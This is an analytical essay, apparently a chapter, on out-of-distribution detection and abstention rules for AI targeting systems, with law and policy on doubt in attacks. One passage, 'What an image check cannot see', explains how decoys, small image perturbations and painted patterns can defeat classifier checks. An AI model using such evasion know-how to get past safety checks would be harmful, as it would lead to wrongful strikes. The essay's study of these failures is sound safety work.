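If snow covers a launcher, or a new camera films it from a steeper angle, the correct label is still on the classifier's list. Researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the images change but the relation between an image and its correct label does not. If the classifier sees a well-drilling rig and the list has no label for it, the shift is semantic, and every label the classifier can give is wrong. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also covers familiar types with unusual features, such as a car with a large bullbar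 or a trailer.

Engineers want the classifier to keep working in snow, and they can retrain it on snowy pictures, but it should give no label for the drilling rig. A check that flagged every snowy picture would make the software useless all winter, even if most of its labels were right.

A change in the base rate alone produces no unusual images, so a check on single images can't notice it.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes inputs outside a system's declared operating limits from inputs that the training data failed to cover. For a traffic-sign detector built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the limits, while a rare European sign is inside them but may appear in too few training pictures for the detector to learn it. Written limits can stop people from using the detector in China, but they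 give no warning about the rare sign.

### Four detectors

Each of the common detectors gives an image a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold.

The maximum softmax score is the classifier's highest output, which is 0.55 for the lorry on the country road. The detector flags images with a low score.

The energy score uses the logits directly. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give it as

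E = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where zₖ is the logit for label k. The lorry's exponentials of about 11, 8 and 1 add up to 20, so its energy is −3.0. If all three logits were higher by 3, the softmax outputs would still be 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, but the energy would be −6.0. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which tends to be higher for images that match what the model has learned. A high energy therefore suggests an unfamiliar image.

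The other two detectors look one step earlier, at the features. These are the numbers, often several hundred per image, from which the network's last layer computes the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, allowing for how much each feature normally varies:

D² = min over classes c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here f is the image's list of features, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features within classes. Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 4. An image that differs from the average by 3 units on only the first feature has a D² of 3²/1², or 9. An image that differs by 6 units on only the second feature has a D² of 6²/4², or 2.25. The second image is less unusual even though it is twice as far from the average.

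The nearest-neighbour method makes no assumption about the shape of each class:

1. Run a set of reference images through the network and scale each list of features to length 1.
2. For each reference image, measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the set.
3. Sort the distances and set the threshold so that only 1% exceed it. With 10,000 images, this is the 9,900th distance.
4. Flag a new image if its distance to its k-th nearest reference image is above the threshold.

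By design, this flags about 1% of familiar images. The engineers don't need any foreign examples to set it up.

### Measuring a detector

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

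AUROC averages over all thresholds, but an operator uses only one. Researchers therefore also report the false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, define this rate as the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the foreign ones. Some papers instead report the share of foreign inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

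The two definitions give very different results. Suppose 100 of the province's 10,000 vehicles are drilling rigs, which the classifier has never seen, and a paper reports a rate of 60%. Under the first definition, the detector flags 95 rigs and 5,940 familiar vehicles. Under the second, it flags 40 rigs and 495 familiar vehicles, and misses the other 60 rigs. Even in the second case, only 7.5% of the flags are for rigs, because rigs are rare.

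### The wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better formulas can't fix these methods. In their account, scores based on logits measure how unsure the model is about which listed label to assign, and scores based on distances measure how unusual the features are. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution. They also argue that training a classifier only on familiar classes does not push it to learn the features that distinguish other things from those classes.

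To demonstrate this, they trained a small network to classify pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with about 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs, and it gave dogs almost the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A classifier trained to tell launchers from cars and tanks might confuse launchers and drilling rigs in the same way.

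Training on only three classes is an extreme case, but Li and colleagues found similar problems in networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. As a best case, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, which no real detector could do in advance. Even this classifier could not fully separate the hardest foreign set from the familiar images. Using only the most informative features for a given foreign set raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method by more than ten percentage points on average. But the features that worked best for one foreign set made detection worse on others, so engineers would need to know in advance what kind of foreign images the system would encounter.

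Uncertainty about the label is also a poor sign that an image is unlike the training data. A model may be uncertain about a familiar photograph because it shows several objects that could each be the label. Logit-based scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Models were also as confident on pictures of striped textures as on familiar photographs. Across 14 models, a threshold on these scores that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, over 60% of unfamiliar ones.

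Modelling the familiar data more accurately does not solve the problem either. As Paplhám and colleagues explain, the best possible score is the ratio

p(x | foreign) / p(x | familiar)

which depends on what foreign inputs look like. Suppose familiar readings average 0 and foreign ones average 2, both with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. Readings of 3 and −3 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so a detector that knows only the familiar data must treat them alike. But 3 is about 55 times as likely to occur among foreign readings as among familiar ones, whereas −3 is about 3,000 times less likely.

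Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Train the model to be unsure about a set of foreign images | It detected most new classes better, but its accuracy on known classes in new conditions fell by over 10% |
| Add an "other" class | With cups and skyscrapers as "other", it worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice, which were closer to the known classes |
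| Measure uncertainty about the model itself | This became less useful as the training data grew, because the model became sure of itself everywhere |
| Use larger models and more data | Detection improved slowly, and even the largest model's features left over 5% error in the best case |

### Judging a check by the errors it prevents

An officer with a doubtful label only needs the check to stop wrong labels from getting through, and it may do so even if it is bad at telling whether an image comes from a different distribution. This is the best reply to Li and colleagues, and it has some experimental support. *MOOD* (2026), a test of out-of-distribution detectors on predictions about materials, found an average AUROC near chance. Yet for every detector it reports, discarding the predictions with the most suspicious scores typically reduced the error more than discarding at random.

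Combining scores can also help. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) removed the feature directions that mainly separate the classes, because the softmax score already uses that information, then measured the remaining features' distance from training examples of the predicted class. Adding this distance to the softmax score ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well as softmax alone in 382 of 385 tests on shifted images. But the gains can be tiny, such as 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of AUROC for two versions of one network.

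Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if they are always at least some fixed distance from familiar ones. It is not enough for the two groups not to overlap. Random static is far from any picture of a vehicle, but a drilling rig may be too close to a launcher because the two share a chassis and outline.

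Some poor results come from faulty tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an AUROC of 0.326 to a test that counted office memos as foreign even though the model had trained on them. After he removed memos from the training data, the same detector scored 0.911. But his corrected tests support part of Li and colleagues' case, because a classifier trained on labelled foreign examples separated foreign inputs from familiar ones better than any detector without such examples.

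The reply therefore works only for checks that someone has tested against the classifier's own mistakes. A good score for spotting foreign images can't replace that test. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network. These are average AUROCs for three of the detectors, including GRAM, which uses statistics from several layers of the network:

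| Detector | Wrong answers v. right answers, familiar images | Foreign images v. rightly labelled familiar ones | Foreign images v. wrongly labelled familiar ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM is very good at detecting images unlike the training data but useless for finding the classifier's mistakes on familiar images. Softmax finds those mistakes best, but it often fails to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the model misclassified. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends using two scores with separate thresholds, one for unfamiliar inputs and one for likely errors. Adding the score for unfamiliar inputs helped clearly when those inputs were very different from the training data, but only marginally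 when they were similar to it.

Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods on a set of small photographs, each labelled by about fifty people. They ranked the methods twice, once by how well each detected foreign images and once by how well each identified avoidable error, meaning error beyond what the best possible model would make. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for similar foreign images and 0.04 for very different ones, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47, on a set of faces with estimated ages.

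### Radar images of military vehicles

The study closest to targeting, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), comes from US Navy and Air Force laboratories. Its classifiers had to recognise ten types of vehicle in synthetic aperture radar images, which are pictures of the ground built from radar echoes.

Real radar images are expensive to collect, so the researchers trained on 806 simulated ones and added heavy random noise to make the models less sensitive to background detail. They chose the noise level by testing on real images taken from about 17 degrees above the horizon. The models' accuracy on those images ranged from 11% to 26% without noise and from 73% to 92% at the chosen level. The researchers then trained 50 models that differed only in their random starting points, and applied the nearest-neighbour method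 with a threshold meant to flag 1% of noisy simulated images.

They examined four of the 50 models in detail, chosen to span the range of accuracy. Their results, with the average accuracy of all 50, were:

| Test images | Number | Flagged (four models) | Labelled correctly (four models) | Average accuracy (50 models) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, with noise | 10,000 | 1–2% | 94–96% | 94% |
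| Simulated, without noise | 1,345 | 48–92% | 91–99% | 94% |
| Real radar, similar angles | 1,345 | 16–32% | 69–87% | 79% |
| Real radar, about 30 degrees | 114 | 82–96% | 26–81% | 54% |
| Photographs of small objects | 7,200 | 100% | no correct label | – |
| Random noise | 7,200 | 100% | no correct label | – |

Every model flagged more of the clean simulated images than of the real ones at similar angles, but also labelled more of the clean images correctly. The clean images were unfamiliar because the models had trained only on noisy ones, but they were probably also easier to recognise. Using the share of flagged images to predict accuracy would have wrongly suggested that the models were more accurate on the real images.

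The paper also separates flagged from unflagged images within each set. For model D, the most accurate of the four on the real images, the percentages work out as follows:

| Model D | Flagged, right | Flagged, wrong | Unflagged, right | Unflagged, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, without noise | 1,135 | 83 | 122 | 5 |
| Real radar, similar angles | 336 | 96 | 837 | 76 |

If staff rejected every flagged image, they would lose about 14 right answers for each error they avoided on the clean simulated images. On the real images, they would lose 3.5 right answers per error, and accuracy on the remaining images would rise from 87% to 92%. The flag was about 1.04 times as likely to appear on an error as on a right answer in the simulated set, and about 1.95 times as likely in the real set. Model B was right on 92% of the flagged clean images and 83% of the unflagged ones.

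On the steep-angle images, the share a model flagged was a poor guide to its accuracy. Model D flagged the most, 96%, but was correct on 81% of the set, while Model A flagged 88% and was correct on only 26%. The comparison is rough because the set has just 114 images of two vehicle types. Across all 50 models, flagging fewer images was significantly correlated with higher accuracy only on the real images at similar angles, and that correlation was weak, at about 0.36.

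Rainey and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution detection cannot replace measuring accuracy, and their comparison between sets supports this. But among the real images at similar angles, the odds of an error were 1.6 to 2.0 times as high for flagged images as for unflagged ones, for all four models. A flag is therefore a useful reason to look again, though these ratios are far weaker than the detector's ratio of 18 in the province example. The result also comes from one detection method and one family of small networks. The researchers write that a second method gave similar results, but they have not yet published the details.

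### Finding a new scanner or finding an error

An ultrasound study helps to explain why the images unfamiliar to a classifier are not always the ones it gets wrong. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) wanted a classifier to recognise which part of a fetus an image showed. They also trained models to identify the scanner, the type of image file or the mother's weight group. For each of the four tasks, they used eight uncertainty methods and trained five models per method from different random starts, for a total of 160 models.

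The models trained to identify scanners were best at detecting images from other sites, including lower-quality images from African clinics with less advanced equipment. But they were worse than models trained on the body parts themselves at determining when the body-part classifier should abstain.

A scanner model responds to texture and noise, so it may reject an image in which the anatomy is clear. The body-part classifier's own uncertainty is more closely related to whether it can distinguish a thigh bone from an abdomen, which is what matters here. Similarly, a check that detects a new drone camera can alert staff that conditions have changed, but may be a poor guide to which lorries the classifier has mislabelled. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing and testing a method for the specific job.

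### When the classifier changes

Retraining a model can weaken an out-of-distribution check that used to work. Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to detect unfamiliar inputs better, but only up to 76% accuracy, the level of their standard network. Above that, detection became slightly worse as accuracy rose. Which detector worked best also depended heavily on the training method. A military that retrains a classifier overnight, as the Americans did for Ukraine, therefore has to retest the check.

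Some models adjust themselves to new conditions while in use. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested such methods on distorted photographs of known objects mixed with pictures of house numbers, which were not in the model's training data. With one method, SoTTA, accuracy on the known objects rose from 81.7% to 86.3%, but the AUROC for detecting the house numbers fell from 0.779 to 0.681. Another, UniEnt, improved both figures. But at the threshold that best balanced the two tasks, it rejected about 90% of the house numbers and correctly accepted and labelled only 65% of the known objects.

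### What an image check cannot see

An out-of-distribution check on images only compares a picture with the training pictures, so it cannot detect that the record attached to a familiar picture is wrong. It would probably have passed an image of the school in Minab, an ordinary building, because it has no access to the date of a database entry or to how a building is currently used.

An image check would also fail to detect that a tracker had swapped the identities of two lorries while they were behind a barn, or that a bent camera mount had shifted every position by 30 metres, because each picture would still show a normal lorry on a normal road.

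Deliberate deception can defeat the check. The more closely a decoy launcher resembles the launchers in the training data, the less likely the check is to flag it. Small changes to an image can also mislead a classifier without making the image look strange. Jaziri and colleagues found that, on several detectors, images altered this way scored closer to ordinary images than pictures of butterflies or handwritten digits did. An enemy might also paint odd patterns on real launchers to trigger flags. This would mainly cause missed targets, but crews who see many pointless flags may start to ignore them.

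### Where the checks help

All four radar models flagged all 14,400 photographs and noise images. A targeting system can receive inputs this strange when a cable fails, software sends it the wrong kind of file or a lens ices over. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, vibrating mounts and confused units of measurement among the causes of distribution shift. The check needs no new observation, so even an air-defence crew with seconds to decide could use it to learn that a sensor is sending meaningless data.

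The checks are also more informative about a batch of images than about a single one. A detector that flags 1% of familiar images should flag about 10 in 1,000, give or take 3 if the images are independent. Model C, which flagged the fewest real radar images, would still flag about 158 in 1,000 of them. Chance could not explain that, so staff would know that the images had changed somehow. To find out whether accuracy had fallen, they would still have to test the classifier on some labelled images from the new source, because the clean simulated images produced even more flags but were easier to classify.

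A monitor like this might have helped with the experimental Air Force program whose confidence stayed high after the sensor's angle changed. In the radar study, changing to a steeper angle triggered flags on more than 80% of the images for all four models.

After such an alarm, staff must find out what changed. Jaziri and colleagues prove that different kinds of shift can produce the same distribution of any single score, so the score alone can't always distinguish a dirty lens from a new type of vehicle. Their method takes several measurements while an image-generating model removes noise from the picture in steps. In their tests, it detected unfamiliar inputs at least as well as the leading methods and could also sort them by type of shift. Such a method can recognise only the types for which engineers have examples, but these could include common sensor faults.

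## When should a system decline to recommend a target?

A low confidence score or an out-of-distribution flag can prevent a wrongful strike only if the system has a rule for when to withhold a recommendation. The rule has to weigh the harm of a wrong recommendation against the harm of withholding a right one. The best-known version is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines that can reject an input instead of labelling it.

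### Recommend, dismiss or refer

Suppose a system gives a calibrated probability p that an object is a lawful target, and a strike follows every recommendation. Count a missed target as a cost of 1 and a wrongful strike as a cost of 100. Recommending the object then has an expected cost of 100(1 − p), and dismissing it has an expected cost of p. Recommending is cheaper when

100(1 − p) < p, or p > 100/101, which is about 99.0%

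The vehicle that both the drone and the satellite flagged had a 76.6% chance of being a launcher. Even if every launcher is a lawful target, the expected loss is 23.4 from recommending it and 0.77 from dismissing it, so the system should not recommend it. A third independent alert raised the chance to 98.3%, which is still too low to justify a recommendation. A fourth would raise it to 99.9%, which is high enough.

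The system can also refer the case to a person. Suppose a referral costs 0.2 in time and delay, and the reviewer always finds the right answer. Recommending is cheaper than referring when 100(1 − p) is below 0.2, and dismissing is cheaper than referring when p is below 0.2. That produces three regions:

| Action | Expected cost | Cheapest when p is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommend | 100(1 − p) | above 99.8% |
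| Refer | 0.2 | between 20% and 99.8% |
| Dismiss | p | below 20% |

The vehicle at 76.6% should therefore go to a reviewer. Chow's original rule assigns every error the same penalty, so it rejects an input whenever the probability that the best label is wrong exceeds the penalty for rejecting.

Real reviewers make mistakes, which changes the result. The reviewer with a fresh photograph in the earlier example approved 90% of real launchers and 10% of false alerts. That reviewer's approval has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the vehicle's chance from 76.6% to 96.7%, still short of 99.0%. If approval led straight to a strike, referring the vehicle would have an expected loss of about 2.6, more than three times that of dismissing it. With these losses, the staff should treat the reviewer's approval as one more piece of evidence, not as permission to fire.

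### Who decides that a wrongful strike is 100 times worse?

If a wrongful strike is k times as bad as a missed target, the threshold without referral is k/(k + 1). It is 50% when k is 1, 90.9% when k is 10 and 99.9% when k is 1,000. Testing the software cannot show how many missed launchers are as bad as one family killed by mistake. That depends on whom the launcher might kill later, how certain that is, and how much risk soldiers should accept to spare civilians. Governments and commanders have to make that judgement within the law and are accountable for it.

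Even if a staff never discusses the ratio, its decisions to strike imply one, and stating it openly lets other people object to it. If a staff strikes at 50% confidence, it is acting as if killing the wrong people were no worse than letting a target go. If commanders knowingly accepted a list of names that was 90% right, as Kahn and colleagues suggest Israeli commanders did with Lavender, they acted as if a wrongful strike were at most about nine times as bad as a missed target.

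One ratio can't fit every case, either. Missing a launcher that is about to fire on a town is much worse than missing one in a depot, because the launcher in the depot will probably still be there tomorrow.

### Risk and coverage

Engineers can show what each threshold would do before anyone chooses one. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system gives a recommendation, and risk is the share of those recommendations that are wrong. For the list of 100 objects with probabilities of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, and with a wrongful strike again counted as 100 missed targets:

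| Objects recommended | Coverage | Expected wrong | Risk | Total expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 31 | 31% | 3,100 |
| 0.75 and above | 50% | 8.5 | 17% | 878 |
| 0.95 only | 20% | 1 | 5% | 150 |
| None | 0% | 0 | – | 69 |

A risk-coverage curve plots risk (the fourth column) against coverage (the second) for every possible threshold. If the scores were unrelated to the truth, the curve would be flat at 31%. The more steeply it falls as coverage shrinks, the more the system gains by abstaining.

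The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly overconfident model can still have a good curve. It is therefore safer to choose a threshold from measured risk than from the confidence percentage on the screen. But like calibration, the curve holds only in conditions similar to those in which engineers measured it.

Recommending nothing from this list gives the lowest expected loss. Even the objects most likely to be valid targets have a 5% chance of being misidentified, which is too high if a wrongful strike counts as 100 times as bad as a missed target.

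### Teaching a model to defer

A confidence threshold can make a model abstain even if it was trained only to choose between "target" and "not a target". Learned deferral instead trains the model on examples of a third label, "not enough evidence". Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, built such a model to classify short texts as YES, NO or TBD. The user then sets a threshold for each label, and a case that meets none of them also becomes TBD. Chandrasekaran, who works for a software company, argues that training on ambiguous examples teaches the model to recognize insufficient evidence, whereas a threshold alone treats all low scores alike.

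The model chose the right label in 82.6% of 44,597 test cases. It did worst on TBD, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.80, against 0.83 for YES and 0.85 for NO. It was therefore less reliable at recognising when to defer than at recognising when to answer YES or NO. Chandrasekaran notes that acting when the correct label is TBD can be the worse mistake.

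The results concern text, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work on drone images. A more basic limit is that a deferral label, like an added "other" class, helps only with the kinds of doubt that the developers anticipated. A targeting model could learn to defer on blurred lorries if its training set had enough of them, but the system needs other checks for unanticipated kinds of doubt.

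### Why a high score should not cancel a veto

A confidence score is reliable only if the sensor works, the records are current and the input resembles the training data. A veto is a separate check on one of these conditions. If that condition isn't met, the system withholds its recommendation, however high the score is.

The arithmetic for old data shows why. Let s be the probability that a building is a lawful target if its record is still accurate, v the chance that the record is out of date, and b the chance that the building is a lawful target even so. The overall probability is

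p = (1 − v)s + vb

If a building's record is seven years old and 2% of buildings of its type change use each year, v is 13.2%. With b at 10%, an s of 99.9% gives a p of 88.0%, and even an s of 100% gives only 88.1%. A higher score can't raise p past that limit because the score doesn't account for the chance that the building's use has changed. Somebody has to reduce v by finding out what the building is used for now.

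A staff can use the same formula to decide when to apply the veto. With a b of 10% and a threshold of 99.0%, even a perfect s is too low once the record is about six and a half months old. If only 0.5% of such buildings change use each year, that point comes after about two years and two months. These rates are also invented, but a military could estimate real ones from its own corrections.

A sensor fault can have an even larger effect. In the example of the silent aircraft, a certain failure of the identification equipment lowered the chance of a missile from 96% to 20%.

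Unfamiliar inputs are harder to handle because the checks for them are weak, and dismissing every flagged image would discard many correct answers. Yet even a weak flag matters near a very high threshold. If a flag doubles the odds of an error, close to what Rainey and colleagues found for real radar images at similar angles, a 99.5% chance of being correct drops to 99.0%, which is right at the threshold. A flag should therefore block the recommendation and send the case to reviewers rather than dismiss it. Reviewers can use the score to decide which flagged cases to look at first, as long as the score doesn't lift the block on any of them.

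If designers instead blended confidence, sensor health and the age of the data into one reliability figure, a very clear picture could make up for a very old record, which is the mistake that vetoes are meant to prevent. The figure would also hide which check had failed, so a crew that saw only a reliability of 71% wouldn't know to restart a faulty radar.

### The War College controller

A proposal from the US Army War College would give the confidence score much more power. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, start from a real problem. In a war between large armies, software could find thousands of possible targets within seconds, far more than analysts could inspect one by one. They propose a controller that sets the amount of human checking for each target:

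| Level | What people verify |
| --- | --- |
| Maximum | The output of every stage |
| Moderate | The final authorisation, plus the AI's output wherever its confidence or its estimate of unintended harm misses a strict threshold |
| Minimum | The final authorisation only |

The controller takes the AI's confidence and the commander's risk tolerance as inputs, each from 0 to 100. The commander sets the tolerance with a knob. The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to two categories. In Lowrance and colleagues' example, a tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 as half moderate and half high. Four of the controller's nine rules then apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each rule gives a value of 0 for minimum checking, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum. The controller averages these values using the weights, and chooses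 minimum checking if the result is below 0.25 and maximum if it is above 0.75. If the four rules gave 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average would be 0.5 and the target would get moderate checking.

The risk setting is useful because the commander has to state a tolerance for risk openly, where otherwise a programmer might bury it in a threshold. The controller's other input, confidence, is a problem because Lowrance and colleagues treat the softmax output as a probability. The experimental Air Force program that was right about 25% of the time was 90% confident, which should count mostly or wholly as high. When confidence and the commander's risk tolerance are both high, the controller's rule is minimum checking, so nobody would look at the program's mostly wrong identifications before the final authorisation.

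The controller would fail in the same way under the heavy cloud that Lehmann and colleagues simulated, and would tend to remove human checks just when they were most needed. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers make such mistakes, giving the example of one trained on exposed targets in summer and used on half-hidden ones in winter. They propose retraining the classifier and having analysts search some of the imagery without AI cues. Both are useful, but the controller still couldn't detect the change of season from its two inputs.

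They also rely on the final human decision as a "failsafe measure", but an officer who sees only the image and label that misled the software can't be relied on to catch its mistake.

The design could be repaired, but its confidence input would have to be calibrated for current conditions and the vetoes applied separately from the average. Lowrance and colleagues say that users could add inputs, but if "unfamiliar image" were just one input among several, rules favouring less checking could outweigh it. They report no experiment and call for one, so the controller's performance in practice is unknown.

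### What if reviewers are swamped?

Lowrance and colleagues' worry about queues applies to Chow's rule too. With a referral cost of 0.2, all 100 objects on the example list have probabilities between 20% and 99.8%, so the system refers them all. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take nearly 17 hours.

But the referral cost rises when reviewers are busy, because each referral delays another. If it reaches 0.6, the system dismisses everything below 60% and recommends only above 99.4%. It therefore dismisses the 50 objects at 0.55 and refers the other 50. However high the referral cost rises, the threshold for recommending never falls below 99.0%, because at that point referral stops being worthwhile and the system goes back to choosing only between recommending and dismissing. As long as a wrongful strike counts as far worse than a missed target, the system should respond to overloaded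 reviewers by dismissing doubtful cases rather than recommending them.

About 27 of the 50 dropped objects are real targets, and some of them may kill people before anyone looks at them again. A commander who finds that unacceptable can add reviewers or argue openly for a different cost ratio. Slowing down can also be a deliberate choice. In observations on its own study of AI in military decisions, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross notes that militaries already recognise "tactical patience" as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

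### Errors that cluster in one place

Abstention can lower the overall error rate while making things worse for some people. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 vehicles, most of them in open desert and some in a city, and engineers then raise its threshold. The figures are invented:

| | Recommended before | Wrong before | Recommended after | Wrong after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desert | 900 | 18 (2%) | 700 | 7 (1%) |
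| City | 100 | 20 (20%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 38 (3.8%) | 750 | 22 (2.9%) |

The overall figure looks better, but a recommendation in the city is now more likely to be wrong. This happens when the system makes its mistakes there with high confidence, so a higher threshold removes right answers faster than wrong ones. The ICRC warns of a similar pattern with people, in which a system's built-in assumptions may put some civilians at greater risk, including police officers who legitimately carry weapons. A model that has learned to associate rifles with fighters could be highly confident that an armed police officer is a fighter.

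Engineers can draw a separate risk-coverage curve and set a separate threshold for each area and type of object, much as conformal prediction can use a separate cut-off for each label. Here the system would need a far higher threshold in the city, or would have to make no recommendations there until the model improved. This works only for groups that are recorded in the data and have enough labelled examples. Where there are too few examples to estimate the error rate, the system should abstain.

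### Air defence

For a ship under attack, failing to fire may be the worse error. If letting a real missile through is ten times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, k is 0.1 and the threshold for firing is only 9.1%. The silent contact in the earlier example had a 20% chance of being a missile even with the identification equipment not working at all, so Chow's rule would favour firing at it. A veto that blocked every launch after a sensor fault would protect friendly pilots, but an enemy could cause a fault, or wait for one, and then attack while the ship was unable to defend itself.

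This objection rules out a single default for all uses of force, but the checks are still useful because the result depends heavily on the 20%. Where friendly flights vastly outnumber enemy missiles, as in Iraq in 2003, the contact might have only a 1% chance of being a missile before the query. If the equipment is broken, getting no reply leaves that chance at 1%. If the equipment has a one-in-five chance of a fault, getting no reply raises it to 4.6%. Both are below the 9.1% threshold, so the crew should hold fire. If the equipment certainly works, the chance rises to 50% and the crew should shoot. A crew that knows where its own aircraft are and whether its equipment works can therefore make a much better decision in the same few seconds.

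In air defence, a veto can hand the decision to the crew instead of forbidding fire. When an identification check fails, the system could sound an alarm, show which equipment is broken and switch from automatic to manual, leaving the crew free to shoot at what they still believe is a missile. In a planned attack, an unresolved veto should mean no strike. The more permissive rule should apply only when a weapon is actually incoming, and a tight schedule should not be enough to trigger it.

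### What the law says about doubt

Under article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, an attacker must consider that person a civilian. Under article 52(3), if there is doubt whether the enemy is using a house, school or other object normally dedicated to civilian purposes for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

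The protocol sets no numerical threshold for doubt, and states interpret the word differently. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that article 50(1) applied only to substantial doubt and did not override a commander's duty to protect their troops.

Articles 50(1) and 52(3) limit how commanders can use Chow's rule. The rule lowers the threshold for striking when a target is valuable enough, but under the articles, the value of destroying a target if it is military does not help to resolve doubt about whether it is civilian. Commanders consider that value later, when they weigh striking a military target against the expected harm to nearby civilians. They can use the cost ratio to demand more certainty than the law requires, but not to accept less.

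Article 57 requires feasible precautions, and feasibility depends on time and resources, so it requires more of a staff with a week than of a crew with a minute. Just Security argues that the article requires at least reasonably current data, and that relying on years-old data for a fixed site such as the school in Minab is hard to reconcile with it. The ICRC says that relying solely on the output of one decision support system is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available information. Both readings support declining to recommend a target when the data on it is old. The presumption of civilian use in article 52(3) covers schools, but it applies only when someone doubts that the target is military, and the target database showed the Minab school as a naval building.

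The United States is not a party to the protocol, though Just Security describes article 57 as reflecting binding custom. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to state that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. A July 2023 revision reversed this and instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. In March 2026, Just Security still cited the revised paragraph for the rule that schools are presumed civilian.

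The revision leaves open how strong the information must be, so even an old database label might count. American practice also accepts an attack if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. A planner who has an unresolved warning about the age of the data will find it harder to show that this belief was reasonable than one who had no warning.

### What American policy requires of the machine

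The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, January 2023) contains the nearest thing to an official abstention rule. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements within the time, area and other constraints that their commanders and operators intend. A system that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". These options are close to dismissing the target and referring it to an operator.

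However, the clause is triggered only by a breach of the commander's limits, not by doubt about what the target is. The clause mentions "environmental and operational constraints", so a commander could perhaps make a working identification check one of the limits, but the clause doesn't require one. It does cover supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or mass attacks, which the Department of Defense exempts only from a special review by senior officials. Like the rest of the directive, it does not apply to decision support systems such as Maven.

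The 2023 text may no longer be current. It was still the latest version in March 2026, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is not clear from public sources whether the Pentagon has issued the update or, if so, whether it changed the clause.

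*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the new version should treat software that selects targets and directs weapons as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring much more of the targeting chain under the clause. But CSIS's proposed definition covers software able to select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", so a system that waits for a person's approval might still fall outside it.

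Provisions in Congress's annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The article adds that the text does not spell out what human judgment would look like. Allied policies are just as general. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", neither of which specifies how uncertain a system must be before it should decline to recommend a target.

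### Lifting a veto

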